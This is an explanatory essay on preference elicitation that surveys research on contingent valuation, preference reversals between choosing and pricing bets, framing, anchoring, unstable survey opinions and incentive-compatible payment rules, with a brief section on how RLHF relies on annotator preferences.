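# Preference elicitation and how asking and influence change what people say they want

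## What is a preference, and what does it take to find one out by asking?

Preference elicitation is the practice of finding out what people want, either by asking them or by watching what they choose. Economists do it to put a value on clean air, firms do it before they launch a product, and AI developers do it to train language models. They all face the same difficulty, which is that an answer or a choice may not show what a person wants. Suppose a host offers a guest dessert from a basket with one apple left. The guest declines it out of politeness, but she would have taken the apple if there had also been an orange.

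The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) uses this case against the plausible rule that removing an option a person wasn't going to pick should not change her choice among the rest. The guest breaks the rule, yet nobody thinks she is confused. A host who heard only her first answer would wrongly conclude that she doesn't care for apples. We can make her choices consistent by treating "the last apple" and "an apple" as different options. That is reasonable, but if every change in the question creates a new option, no answer can contradict another, and the host can't learn much from any answer about what she would say next time.

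### Preferences, utilities and two kinds of evidence

A preference is a value judgement in which a person ranks one option over another, as in "Ana prefers coffee to tea." "Coffee contains caffeine" is a fact, not a value judgement. "Coffee is good" makes no comparison, and "coffee is better than tea" omits whose view it is.

Utility is a number assigned to each option so that preferred options get larger numbers, which means u(coffee) > u(tea) exactly when Ana prefers coffee to tea. Only the order of these numbers matters, so utilities of 3, 2 and 1 for coffee, tea and water describe the same preferences as 300, 2 and 1. The standard way to find out how much she prefers coffee, due to Frank Ramsey and later to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, is to offer her gambles. Suppose coffee is given a utility of 1 and water a utility of 0. If Ana is indifferent between tea for certain and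 a gamble with a 70% chance of coffee and a 30% chance of water, then tea gets 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7. These utilities summarize what she would choose rather than measure her pleasure, which is roughly what earlier economists meant by the word.

Elicitation is any procedure for finding out a preference, such as a choice, a price, a rating or an interview. Carson and Czajkowski's *The Discrete Choice Experiment Approach to Environmental Contingent Valuation* divides the evidence into choices that people make in actual markets and choices that they make in surveys. A revealed preference is inferred from what a person actually chooses, while a stated preference is one she reports in answer to a question.

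In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preferences by choices, without reference to mental states, and some economists still understand preferences that way. But choices depend on beliefs as well as wants. Someone who buys fluoride toothpaste because she thinks fluoride prevents cavities would buy a different tube if she stopped believing that, though she would want healthy teeth just as much. People also have preferences about things they will never get to choose, such as which prize they win in a lottery, and asking is almost the only way to learn those. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that an answer can be treated as a report from someone with a privileged view of her own mind, or as behaviour that itself needs explaining. Treating it as a report without checking it often causes problems.

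### What has to be true for an answer to count

Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, in *Knowing What You Want* (1980), described it as an "article of faith" among researchers that people have reasonably well-defined opinions about what is desirable, so that careful questions work as neutral instruments. Spelled out, the faith comes to this:

- Completeness: for any two options, the person prefers one of them or is indifferent. Someone who can rank two office jobs but has no idea how either compares with a year at sea has incomplete preferences.
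- Transitivity: if she prefers the train to the bus and the bus to the car, she prefers the train to the car.
- Stability over time: the ranking lasts from the moment of asking until somebody acts on the answer. A child's birthday list from March should still be good in June.
- Procedure invariance: equivalent ways of asking yield the same ranking. A tenant who picks flat A over flat B should also name a higher rent for flat A.

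People may not have a preference between two options, even when asked to choose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of whether one would rather lose the pyramids of Giza or the giant panda. More thought settles some questions like this, but in others the two losses may have no common measure, and then the person has no ranking to report. Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and Slovic (2012), in *Constructing Preferences From Labile Values*, treat such gaps as normal. In their view, nobody can know what they want in every possible situation, so people work out specific preferences from more basic values when they have to.

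The usual defence of transitivity is that breaking it costs money. A stamp collector who prefers stamp A to B, B to C and C to A, and who will pay ten cents for each improvement, can swap A for C, C for B and B for A, and end up with her original stamp and thirty cents less. This is a good reason to want transitive preferences, at least if someone is offering those trades, but it doesn't show that people have them. For example, if a thousand cups of coffee each contain one more grain of sugar than the last, a person who takes her coffee black will be indifferent between any two neighbouring cups and still prefer the first to the thousandth.

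A preference can be unstable even when a person's tastes, in the ordinary sense, stay the same. A person may prefer one apple today to two apples tomorrow, yet say today that she would rather have two apples in 51 days than one apple in 50. If she is still as impatient on day 50, she will want the single apple, and her earlier answer will no longer be true.

Procedure invariance gets the most attention in this field because all measurement relies on something like it. Slovic, in *The Construction of Preference* (1995), compares it to weighing. Two objects rank the same by weight whether they are compared on a pan balance or weighed one at a time on a sliding scale. With preferences, however, people often choose one option but put a higher price on the other, which psychologists call preference reversal. Without invariance, no single utility function can describe what a person wants, because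 choosing and pricing would each require a different function.

### One park, one figure, three problems

Slovic opens with an old joke about three baseball umpires, which Amos Tversky and Richard Thaler had applied to values. The first umpire calls pitches as he sees them, and people might likewise read their values as they would a body temperature, with some error. The second calls them as they are, and people might know their values as they know the multiplication table. The third says "they ain't nothing till I call them," and people might make up their values while answering. Asking could also change what people value afterward, a possibility the joke leaves out.

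Suppose a city council asks a resident how much the park at the end of her street is worth to her, and she says $40 a year. Economists call this method contingent valuation. *Valuing Environmental Resources* (Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1992) describes it as imagining a market for something that has no price and asking people what they would pay there. According to the website Ecosystem Valuation, it is the most widely used way to estimate what places are worth to people who don't use them, and the most controversial way to value goods that have no market. The resident's answer of $40 might mean several things.

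She may be misreporting a want that she has. The park is really worth $90 a year to her, but she suspects that the council will use the survey to set a local charge, so she names a lower figure. Samuelson warned in 1954 that people have a selfish interest in giving "false signals" about public goods, and many economists took this as grounds for ignoring surveys. Richard Carson, Theodore Groves and Mark Machina, in the Environmental Law Institute's *Stated Preference* (2000), the proceedings of a workshop for the US Environmental Protection Agency, think they drew the wrong lesson. A respondent who believes that her answer may affect the outcome, and who cares about the outcome, will answer so as to get what she wants. Whether that involves lying depends on the question. In a binding yes-or-no vote on keeping the park for $60 a year, she can do no better than vote yes. If she thinks her answer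 affects nothing, economic theory makes no prediction at all about what she will say. The remedy for strategic misreporting is therefore to change the incentives, by giving the answer consequences and picking a format in which honesty pays. (Some misreporting is innocent. Tell people that a project will cost an implausible amount, and they are likely to substitute the cost they expect and answer on that basis. Clearer and more believable questions are the cure there.)

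Or she may have had no figure in mind until she was asked. Gregory and colleagues imagine goods along a line, from groceries, through appliances, cars and houses, to wilderness and endangered species. People have paid for groceries so often that a price expresses their wants fairly well. They may care a great deal about wilderness and still have no dollar value for it in mind. The best evidence Gregory and colleagues give is a 1979 experiment in which people judged how serious a death from each of 34 causes was for society, as a multiple of a standard loss. The standard loss was $1,000,000 for one group and $10,000 for the other. If people had already had dollar values in mind, the second group's multiples should have been a hundred times larger, but they were almost the same. A death caused by alcohol, for example, came out at 0.91 of the standard in one group and 0.89 in the other. Other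 explanations are possible, as Gregory and colleagues admit, but people seem to have had a firm ordering of the causes and no money value for any of them.

Better incentives won't help this resident, because she isn't hiding anything. She needs help working out what the shade and the playground are worth to her, and what else she could do with the money. Gregory and colleagues want survey designers to act like architects, who build a defensible value, rather than archaeologists, who expect to dig one up. A figure built on the spot can still have some basis. John Payne and David Schkade, also in the Environmental Law Institute proceedings, had people value five environmental goods in random order. The total for all five changed with the order, though it shouldn't have, but preventing oil spills ranked first however they asked.

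Somebody may also have changed what she wants. Last year she would have given up $5 for the park. Then the council ran a campaign with photographs of herons, she started walking through the park on her way to work, and her honest, settled figure is now $40. The answer is accurate, but it is a problem if the council counts it as a reason for keeping the park, because the council created the preference it is now measuring. Stronger incentives or a more patient interview would still produce an answer of $40. To notice the change, somebody must have asked her earlier or must compare her with people who didn't see the campaign. Somebody must then decide whether the $5 or the $40 should count, and no measurement can settle that.

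Some economists would deny that her preferences changed. George Stigler and Gary Becker argued in 1977 that addiction, fashion and the effects of marketing can all be explained by changes in information, prices and incomes, with preferences staying fixed. Perhaps she always cared about herons and only learned that there were some. That may well be part of the explanation, and a campaign that only informed her seems less worrying than one that influenced her in some other way. But it is hard to believe that preferences never change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points to wants that shift with blood sugar, hormones and age, to the tastes that most people remember outgrowing, and to self-restraint, which makes little sense unless a person can change her own appetites.

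In a real survey, all of this can happen to the same respondent, but a researcher can still partly distinguish the cases. If raising the stakes changes her answer of $40, she was probably misreporting. If asking an equivalent question in different words changes it, she was probably making it up as she answered. If neither changes it, the $40 is her own preference, though how she came to have it is still an open question.

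### Who asks, and why

Governments ask people about their preferences because they have to compare costs with benefits that nobody sells. A 1993 executive order told US agencies to make this comparison for any regulation with an expected economic impact above $100 million a year, and for many environmental goods, surveys are the only way available to value the benefits. Firms ask before they change a product, and pollsters ask about policies that some respondents have never considered. According to Carson, Groves and Machina, businesses and governments were spending billions of dollars a year on surveys by 2000. Recommender systems, the programs that pick which videos, posts or products a person sees, learn from ratings as well as clicks and viewing time, so they mix stated with revealed preferences. Unlike surveys, they keep acting on the person whose preferences they are estimating.

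Developers of language models ask because it is very hard to write down what makes an answer good, and much easier to recognise a good one. Their main method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It has three steps:

1. The language model writes two answers to the same request, and an annotator (a person paid to compare or rate model outputs) picks the better one. Many annotators do this many times.
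2. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those picks. It gives any answer a score, usually on the Bradley-Terry assumption that the chance of one answer beating another depends on the gap between their scores.
3. Developers train the language model further, so that it produces answers to which the reward model gives high scores.

No annotator needs to be present in the last step, because the language model learns from a prediction of what annotators would have picked. Any flaw in their picks can therefore become part of the training goal.

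Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, say RLHF assumes that the annotator has a preference about the answers, that the task captures it, and that pooling many annotators' picks recovers the truth when they disagree. They accept that this is reasonable where one answer is plainly better, but doubt it where annotators have to judge qualities such as political neutrality or emotional support. Some annotators will have no view and click anyway, and developers should drop those picks or give them less weight. Others will form a view on the spot, which calls for a better-designed task. Two annotators who disagree about which answer is more "helpful" may mean different things by the word, such as "informative" and "comforting", in which case the instructions need fixing. It makes sense to ask how to combine or represent annotators' preferences only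 when those preferences are real and differ.

That covers faulty reports and wants formed while answering, but not wants that somebody has changed. The omission matters little for an annotator who rates a batch of answers and then stops, but it matters more if a company trains its chatbot on the approval of the people who talk to it every day.

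## Do people give different answers when the same question is put in different ways?

Very often they do. The best-studied example uses two bets that are worth almost the same on average:

- The safer bet gives a 35 in 36 chance of winning $4 and a 1 in 36 chance of losing $1. Its expected value, meaning the average result over many plays, is (35 × $4 − 1 × $1) / 36 = $3.86.
- The long shot gives an 11 in 36 chance of winning $16 and a 25 in 36 chance of losing $1.50. Its expected value is (11 × $16 − 25 × $1.50) / 36 = $3.85.

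When asked which of two bets they would rather play, many people pick the safer one over the long shot. But when then asked for the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, many of them want more for the long shot. Someone who would sell the safer bet for $4 and the long shot for $5.50 seems to value the long shot more, even though she chose to play the safer bet.

### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

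Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic predicted that people would often choose one bet but put a higher price on another. They had noticed in 1968 that people attend mostly to the odds when they choose between bets and mostly to the sums of money when they price them, so they paired safer bets with long shots that offered bigger prizes. *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1971) reports three experiments. In the first, 173 students chose a bet from each pair, did other work for about an hour, and then named their lowest selling price for each bet, with no money at stake. They chose the safer bet about half the time, and in 83% of those cases they later put a higher price on the long shot. When they had chosen the long shot, they priced the safer bet higher only 6% of the time. Indifference doesn't explain the reversals, because the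 students rated the preferences they later reversed as just as strong as the ones they kept.

Another 66 students named the most they would pay for each bet instead of the least they would accept, and the reversal rate fell to 51%. In the last experiment, 14 students played for money, one at a time. They made every choice and set every price three times, and the experimenter reminded them of their earlier answers before the final round. When they chose the safer bet, they still put a higher price on the other one 56% of the time.

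Lichtenstein and Slovic calculated that, for data like theirs, reversals in the two directions should be about equally common if people had the same preference in both tasks and reversed only by accident. But in the first experiment, 42.5% of all responses were reversals in the predicted direction and 3.1% were reversals in the other.

The experimenters also tried to talk 11 of the 14 gamblers out of their answers. Six changed something after a little persuasion and three after a demonstration that their answers would cost them money, while two refused to change anything. Lichtenstein and Slovic give a transcript of one of these interviews, which used the pair of bets above with points in place of dollars. The student had priced the long shot at 550 points and the safer bet at 400. Lichtenstein had him imagine buying the long shot for 550, swapping it for the safer bet, which he preferred,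 and selling that back to her for 401. This left him with no bet and 149 fewer points. He saw the problem, but each answer seemed right to him by itself. He didn't want to cut his price for the long shot to 399, because it was worth more than that to him, and he still said he'd be happier playing the safer bet.

Experienced gamblers also give different answers when the question changes. Lichtenstein and Slovic, in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, took the experiment to a Las Vegas casino, where patrons bet their own money. In one pair, both bets had an expected value of nine 25-cent chips. As Slovic recounts, patrons chose the long shot and the safer bet about equally often, but they priced the long shot higher 88% of the time. Among patrons who had chosen the safer bet, 87% priced the long shot higher.

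Economists had good reason to hope that these experiments were flawed. In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979), David Grether and Charles Plott openly set out to discredit the psychologists' work as applied to economics. They listed 13 objections. People might have had too little money at stake to think carefully, or their winnings during the session might have changed their appetite for risk. They might have been indifferent with no way to say so, haggled because of the word "sell", or behaved oddly because the experimenters were psychologists.

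Grether and Plott paid one group a flat $7 and let another play for real money. Only one randomly drawn decision counted for each person, so winnings from one bet couldn't affect the next. They collected prices with the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak procedure, in which a random offer decides whether people sell, so their best strategy is to name their true price. Among people who had chosen the safer bet, 56% in the flat-pay group and 70% in the real-money group reversed themselves by putting a higher price on the other bet. In case the word "sell" prompted people to haggle, Grether and Plott dropped it in a second experiment and asked for the amount that would leave them indifferent, which made little difference. Real money didn't eliminate the reversals, though these results aren't enough to conclude that it makes people less consistent.

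*Preference Reversal* (Braga, 2003) reviews later attempts to reduce or eliminate preference reversals. Pommerehne, Schneider and Zweifel multiplied the face value of the bets by 100, using play money that they later converted into a share of a real prize fund. The reversal rate was 45%, compared with 67% for the same four pairs of bets in Grether and Plott's study. Robert Reilly put each participant's cash on the desk at the start, and found that telling people the bets' expected values reduced reversals but came nowhere near eliminating them. By the mid-1990s, only markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency had got rid of them.

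### Intransitive tastes, bad prices or random choice?

A preference reversal could come from intransitive preferences, in which case no way of asking would produce a consistent ranking. It could also happen when a person's choices are transitive but don't match the prices she gives. Amos Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman distinguished these possibilities in 1990 by adding a fixed sum of cash to the experiment.

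Suppose Maya chooses the safer bet over the long shot, but prices the long shot at $5.50 and the safer bet at $4. The experimenter then offers her a choice between each bet and $4.75, which lies between her two prices. If she takes the long shot over the cash and the cash over the safer bet, her choices are circular, since she chose the safer bet over the long shot. If she takes the cash over both bets, she has overpriced the long shot, because she said it was worth $5.50 and gave it up for less. If she takes both bets over the cash, she has underpriced the safer bet. If she takes the safer bet over the cash and the cash over the long shot, she has made both pricing errors.

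Between 40% and 50% of responses in this study were reversals, and Slovic reports that only 10% of the reversals were intransitive. Nearly two-thirds came from overpricing the long shot, and the remaining quarter or so involved underpricing the safer bet, with or without overpricing the long shot. "Overpricing" and "underpricing" here are judged against people's choices, which Slovic notes need not be their true preferences. The study also ruled out a technical objection to how Grether and Plott had collected prices, because it used prices only to decide which bet a person would play.

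Collins and James (2015), in *Response mode and stochastic choice together explain preference reversals*, give random variation in people's choices a larger role. They had 60 people make 90 decisions each. In some decisions, participants owned a bet and named a cash price for it, which is the usual method. In others, they held cash and named the probability of winning a prize, say $40, at which they would trade the cash for the bet. Naming a probability made valuing a bet more like choosing between bets, because the choice task showed the bets as pie charts of probabilities. People reversed their preferences on about 49% of pairs when they answered in cash and 27% when they answered in probabilities, so the units of the answer explain a good deal of the reversals.

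For the rest, Collins and James use a model by the economist Pavlo Blavatskyy, in which people choose partly at random. To compare gambles A and B, the model starts from a baseline C, the best gamble that neither of them falls short of, whatever a person's attitude to risk. Each gamble gets a score for how far its expected utility u exceeds the baseline's, so that s_A = φ(u(A) − u(C)) and s_B = φ(u(B) − u(C)). The chance of choosing A is then

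s_A / (s_A + s_B)

The function φ never decreases, and its shape determines how random the person's choices are. If A beats that baseline by much more than B does, she nearly always picks A, and if the two are close, she often picks the worse one. The price she names is also drawn at random from the range of prices she might have named, so her choice and her price can disagree by chance.

When people answer in probabilities, the fitted model predicts a reversal rate of about 33%, not far from the 27% observed. When they give cash prices, it predicts about 20% in each direction, but the actual rates were 45% in the usual direction and under 4% in the other. Random choice can't produce such a lopsided pattern. Lichtenstein and Slovic made roughly the same point about slips in 1971. Collins and James add that some inconsistency remains even when the units match, and that chance is enough to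 explain it.

They also found that a person's estimated taste for risk under one method didn't predict her taste for risk under another, while her tendency to answer at random did carry over. Fewer reversals did not mean better answers, because two methods can agree when both are distorted in the same way. Participants had to say, for example, what chance of winning $12 was as good as $12 in hand, and the only sensible answer was 100%. Ignoring misses of one cent or one percentage point, 30% failed both checks of this kind when they answered in probabilities, against 17% when they answered in cash.

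### Prices that start from an irrelevant number

In *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec asked 55 business students whether they would buy each of six products for a dollar amount equal to the last two digits of their social security number. The students then stated the most they would pay for each product, knowing they might really have to buy it. The 20% of students with the highest numbers offered about $56 on average for a cordless keyboard, while the 20% with the lowest numbers offered about $16. Depending on the product, the top group offered 2.2 to 3.5 times as much as the bottom group.

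Yet almost everyone offered more for a fine wine than for an average one, and more for the keyboard than for a trackball. The students seemed to know which things they valued more but not how many dollars any of them was worth, a pattern also seen in the study of causes of death that Gregory and colleagues cite.

Several later studies found a smaller anchoring effect or none. *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments* (Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis, 2012) found very weak anchoring for ordinary goods and none for lotteries. *One Swallow Doesn't Make a Summer* (Maniadis, Fabio Tufano and John List, 2014) repeated another of the 2003 experiments, in which people name the payment they would want for listening to an unpleasant noise. It found a smaller effect that wasn't statistically significant. *On the Effect of Anchoring on Valuations When the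 Anchor Is Transparently Uninformative* (Konstantinos Ioannidis, Theo Offerman and Randolph Sloof, 2020) found no effect on the price a large sample of people wanted for a bottle of wine.

The striking ratios rested on small groups, since a fifth of 55 students is 11 people. An irrelevant number probably influences prices in some settings, but much less than the keyboard result suggests. Numbers that look like information are different. If a council's survey opens by asking whether a resident would pay $100 for her park, she may reasonably take $100 as a hint about what parks cost.

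### The same outcomes in other words

Framing changes how the options are described but not the method of asking. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked people to imagine a disease that was expected to kill 600. One group chose between a programme that would save 200 people and a programme with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the certain option. Another group chose between the same options described in terms of deaths. Under the certain option 400 people would die, while the gamble gave a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22% of this group chose the certain option.

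This result has replicated well. In *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, Richard Klein and colleagues (2014) gave the problem to more than 6,000 people in 36 samples. They found a clear effect about half as large as the original, with a standardized difference of roughly 0.6 instead of 1.1.

It is less certain what the framing effect shows about preferences. In *Do Framing Effects Reveal Irrational Choice?*, David Mandel (2014) found that many people read "200 will be saved" as "at least 200 will be saved." On that reading the two descriptions aren't equivalent, so it makes sense to answer them differently. The effect disappeared in his study when the wording said "exactly." But in *Framing Effects Are Robust to Linguistic Disambiguation*, Christina Chick, Valerie Reyna and Jonathan Corbin (2016) reported that the effect persisted with clearer wording. Some of the original gap may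 well have arisen because people understood the two descriptions differently.

### How people put an answer together

Lichtenstein and Slovic attributed the reversals to a shortcut people take when pricing bets. A person who has to answer in dollars starts from the amount she could win, then adjusts downward for the odds and the possible loss, usually by too little. The error is small for the safer bet, because its $4 prize is already close to a fair price. For the long shot, she has to adjust from $16 to about $3.85, and she stops too early. When she chooses between the bets instead, she can compare their odds and prizes directly, so she has no obvious number to start from.

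The experiment with buying prices supports this explanation. Across its 49 pairs of bets, the ratio between the two prizes correlated with which bet people priced higher (0.55) but not with which they chose (−0.03). The possible losses affected people's choices but made no such difference to their prices. People chose the safer bet 73% of the time when the long shot carried the larger loss, and 34% when it carried the smaller one. One student in the experiment with real stakes defended his price for a long shot with a 7 in 36 chance of winning by pointing out that the price was less than half the prize. He admitted that he had looked at the odds when choosing but hadn't thought about them when bidding.

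The idea later became a general hypothesis, called scale compatibility, that a feature counts for more when it is in the same units as the answer. Slovic describes several tests. Reversals fell from 41% to 24% when the prizes were dinners and cinema passes instead of money. People also reversed when no risk was involved. Given a choice between $1,600 in a year and a half and $2,500 in five years, about three-quarters chose the earlier payment, but about three-quarters put a higher immediate cash value on the later one. Schkade and Johnson recorded how long people looked at each part of a bet on a computer screen. Those who reversed spent a larger share of their time on the payoffs when pricing than when choosing, while those who didn't showed little difference.

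Tversky, Shmuel Sattath and Slovic brought such findings together in 1988 in a theory called contingent weighting. In a simple version, where each option has two features, a person's score for it under method m is

V_m = a_m × f(first feature) + b_m × g(second feature)

The functions f and g turn the features into value and are the same for every method of asking, but the weights a_m and b_m depend on the method. If the ratio of the weights changes enough between two methods, the ranking reverses.

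When Tversky and his colleagues asked people to choose between a $55 million road-safety programme and a much cheaper one that would save fewer lives, 67% chose the expensive one. Other groups saw the same problem with one number missing and were asked to fill it in so that the two programmes were equally good. For example, someone who said the expensive programme would have to cost $40 million to match the cheaper one implied that she would choose the cheaper one if the expensive one cost $55 million. Judged by these answers, only 4% favoured the expensive programme. The proposed explanation is that choosing encourages people to go with whatever matters most, which is quick and easy to defend, while filling in a number forces them to trade lives against money.

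This matters for environmental surveys like the council's. In an experiment by Irwin and colleagues that Slovic reports, people compared cleaner air with a better computer. They tended to choose the cleaner air but put a higher dollar value on the computer, and 41% gave opposite rankings under the two methods. There are nobler reasons for wanting clean air, and computers already have prices. A vote and a dollar survey could therefore rank the same two projects in opposite orders.

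Contingent weighting describes how the weights change but doesn't explain the mental process that changes them. Query theory proposes one. Eric Johnson, Gerald Häubl and Anat Keinan (2007), in *Aspects of Endowment*, suggest that people value a thing by asking themselves questions one at a time, and that recalling answers to one question makes answers to the next harder to recall. An owner setting a selling price for a mug first asks herself why she would keep it, then why she would want the money. Someone choosing between a mug and money starts with the money. The owner therefore thinks of more reasons for the mug, and she wants more money for it than the chooser would give up to get it. When the experimenters had people list their reasons in the reverse order, this familiar gap disappeared.

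A label can also change the order in which people think of reasons for and against something. In *A Dirty Word or a Dirty World?* (2010), David Hardisty, Johnson and Elke Weber described the same surcharge on products such as airline tickets as either a carbon tax or a carbon offset. Republicans were much less willing to pay the "tax," and they thought of reasons against it earlier. The label made little difference to Democrats.

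### When there may be no opinion behind the answer

These theories assume that respondents have something from which to construct an answer. The political scientist Philip Converse doubted that they always do. In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), he examined interviews with the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960. When asked whether the government should leave electric power and housing to private business, only about 13 people in 20 took the same side in successive interviews, compared with the 10 in 20 expected by chance. Answers four years apart agreed about as well as answers two years apart, but agreement should have fallen with time if people had been slowly changing their minds. The data fitted a model in which a minority held a fixed view and everyone else gave random answers, which Converse called non-attitudes.

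People will answer questions on which they can't have a view. When George Bishop and colleagues (1980), in *Pseudo-Opinions on Public Affairs*, asked about a "Public Affairs Act" that didn't exist, about a third of respondents gave an opinion. But people whose answers change may still have real opinions. Christopher Achen (1975), in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response*, argued that vague questions make answers unstable even when people's attitudes are settled, and that those attitudes look quite stable after correcting for this effect.

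John Zaller's *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992) gives a third explanation. On his account, people hear arguments from politicians and the press, and those who follow politics hear more of them. They accept most of these arguments, but reject those they can see conflict with their values. This leaves them with a store of considerations that often support different answers. When an interviewer asks a question, they answer according to the balance of the few considerations that come to mind.

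Suppose Daniel has ten considerations about a new power station, six in favour and four against. If three of them come to mind at random and he goes with the majority, he will support it two times in three. The chance that he gives the same answer in two separate interviews is (2/3)² + (1/3)² = 5/9, or 56%, so his answers are less stable than those of Converse's respondents. But he has real reasons on both sides and leans in favour, so he isn't answering at random in Converse's sense.

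Zaller can also explain why earlier questions affect people's answers. In a 1948 survey, little more than a third of Americans said the United States should admit reporters from communist countries. When interviewers first asked whether communist countries should admit American reporters, 73% agreed that the United States should admit theirs. The earlier question had brought fairness to mind. It shouldn't have affected anyone who was answering at random.

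Asking Daniel the same question on many occasions and averaging his answers would reveal which way he leans. If he had no opinion, the average would just settle near 50%. A single answer, whether from a voter or from an annotator comparing two chatbot replies, can't show whether the person has a leaning or no opinion at all.

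## Can rewards for honesty or practice make the answers stable?

Rewards for honesty can make answers only partly stable, and so can practice. A good payment rule removes the reason to lie, but it can't give people a value they don't have. Practice removes some inconsistencies and leaves others largely unchanged.

### Why a random price makes honesty pay

The standard payment rule comes from Gordon Becker, Morris DeGroot and Jacob Marschak, who published it in 1964. Their procedure is incentive-compatible, meaning that reporting one's true preference is one's best strategy. For a buyer it works like this:

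1. She writes down a bid, the most she would pay for a mug.
2. The experimenter draws a price at random, say between $0 and $10.
3. If the price is no higher than her bid, she buys the mug at the drawn price. Otherwise she keeps her money.

Priya's bid determines whether she buys the mug but not what she pays. Suppose she values the mug at $5. If she bids $6, the outcome changes only at prices between $5 and $6. At $5.60, for example, she pays 60 cents more than the mug is worth to her. If she bids $4, the outcome changes only at prices between $4 and $5. At $4.40, for example, she goes home without a mug she would have been glad to buy. Neither bid leaves her better off than bidding $5, whatever the price.

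When all prices up to $10 are equally likely, a bid of b dollars gives her an average gain of

(5b − b²/2) / 10

This comes to $1.25 for a bid of $5 and $1.20 for a bid of $4 or $6, so a mistake of a whole dollar costs her five cents on average. Glenn Harrison argued in 1994 that penalties in such experiments were too small to make people think. He calculated that inconsistent answers in Reilly's study of preference reversals had cost participants 0.64 cents per decision. Braga replies that nobody can observe the price a person should have named, so the real penalty may be much larger. If the error is twice as big as Harrison assumed, it costs four times as much. But when Harrison doubled the penalty by halving the range of random offers, people reversed their preferences about as often as before. Reversals did fall when he made them answer in multiples of one or two dollars, but Colin Camerer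 pointed out that limiting the possible answers could itself reduce reversals, since none would occur "if subjects could report only one price."

### What the proof takes for granted

The case for bidding $5 assumes that the mug is worth $5 to Priya. Suppose instead that she would gladly pay $3, would refuse to pay $8, and has no firm view about prices in between. The procedure gives her a reason not to bid $1 or $9, but it can't help her choose between $4 and $7. She will still write down a number, and the experimenter can't tell whether it reflects a settled value. The business students' bids followed their social security numbers even though the stakes were real.

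People also have to understand the rules for a reward for honesty to work. In *Misconceptions and Game Form Recognition* (2014), Timothy Cason and Charles Plott gave people a card that the experimenters would redeem for $2, and used the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak procedure to ask for their lowest selling price. The right answer was $2, but only about one person in six came within a few cents of it on the first try. Many seem to have thought they would receive whatever price they named. If the item had been a mug, with no known value to check the answers against, an economist might have mistaken these errors for unusual preferences.

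The least obvious assumption is that people obey the independence axiom of expected-utility theory. If someone prefers £3 to a lottery ticket, the axiom implies that she should also prefer a 20% chance of £3 to a 20% chance of the ticket, as long as the other 80% is the same either way. Braga shows why this matters with a ticket worth £2.50 to its owner and a random offer of £1, £2, £3, £4 or £5. If she names £4 instead of £3 as her lowest price, the outcome changes only when the offer is £3, which happens one time in five. She then keeps the ticket instead of getting £3, which must be a mistake under the axiom. But if her feelings about the ticket depend on what else might have happened, £4 could be her best answer, even though she would accept £3 in a straight swap.

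Edi Karni and Zvi Safra proved in 1987 that if a person's preferences violate independence, the procedure will get the value of some gambles wrong. Their example uses the safer bet and the long shot from the original reversal experiments. A person with transitive preferences values the safer bet at $3.07 and the long shot at $3.04, but her best strategy is to price them at $3.43 and $4.33. Because she prices the long shot higher, she would appear to reverse her preference even though she still prefers the safer bet.

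Charles Holt had made a related objection in 1986. Experimenters often pay for one randomly drawn task, as Grether and Plott did. A participant who chooses between two bets and then prices both is therefore facing one large gamble, in which each answer has a one-third chance of counting. If her preferences violate the independence axiom, the bet she chooses as part of this gamble may not be the one she would choose on its own.

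These objections are sound, but they don't explain the reversals people actually make, which were still common when Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman left out the procedure. Holt, Karni and Safra showed that a procedure is incentive-compatible only relative to a theory of how people choose.

### Can practice uncover a preference?

Plott interpreted the failures more hopefully. In *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996), he set out the discovered preference hypothesis, which holds that people have stable preferences but need experience to find out what they are. On this view, people answer unfamiliar questions badly, and their behaviour may at first look erratic or even systematically biased. With practice and feedback, they get used to the task and their choices settle down. Eventually they also learn to anticipate that other people will act sensibly. If the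 hypothesis is right, psychology would explain beginners' mistakes, and the ordinary economic model would explain most of what happens in markets.

Some experiments suggest that real payments make answers more consistent. Peter Bohm had 32 finance students choose between 1,000 Swedish kronor in three months and 1,200 in fifteen months, and also bid for both payments in real auctions. Among those who chose the earlier payment, 15% bid more for the later one, and 18% of the others reversed in the opposite direction, which could easily be chance. In groups whose choices and bids were hypothetical, between 62% and 81% of those who chose the earlier payment bid more for the later one.

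The most important evidence comes from Grether and Cox (1996), in *The preference reversal phenomenon*. They had groups of five people sell the same bet five times in a row, in an auction where the person asking the lowest price sold at the second-lowest. In the first round, 75% of those who chose the safer bet asked more for the long shot. By the fifth, only 28% did, while the opposite reversal, choosing the long shot but asking more for the safer bet, had risen from 8% to 33%. The remaining inconsistencies were therefore no longer mostly in one direction. Another group priced the bets five times under the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak procedure. Their usual reversals fell from 73% to 40%, but nobody made the opposite one in the fifth round, so the bias remained. This last comparison rests on just 20 choices. Apparently, repetition and feedback were not enough to remove the bias, and something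 about the auction also mattered.

Braga suggests two possible explanations. In each round, four of the five sellers failed to sell and had to play the bet, so they found out what it was like to lose on the long shot. The possible loss affected people's later asking prices but not their first ones, which is the kind of discovery Plott had in mind. But people's asking prices also followed the last market price, which was always near the bottom of the group's range. Copying that price would lower asking prices most for the long shot, because people disagreed most about what that bet was worth. They would then look more consistent without having learned anything about their own tastes.

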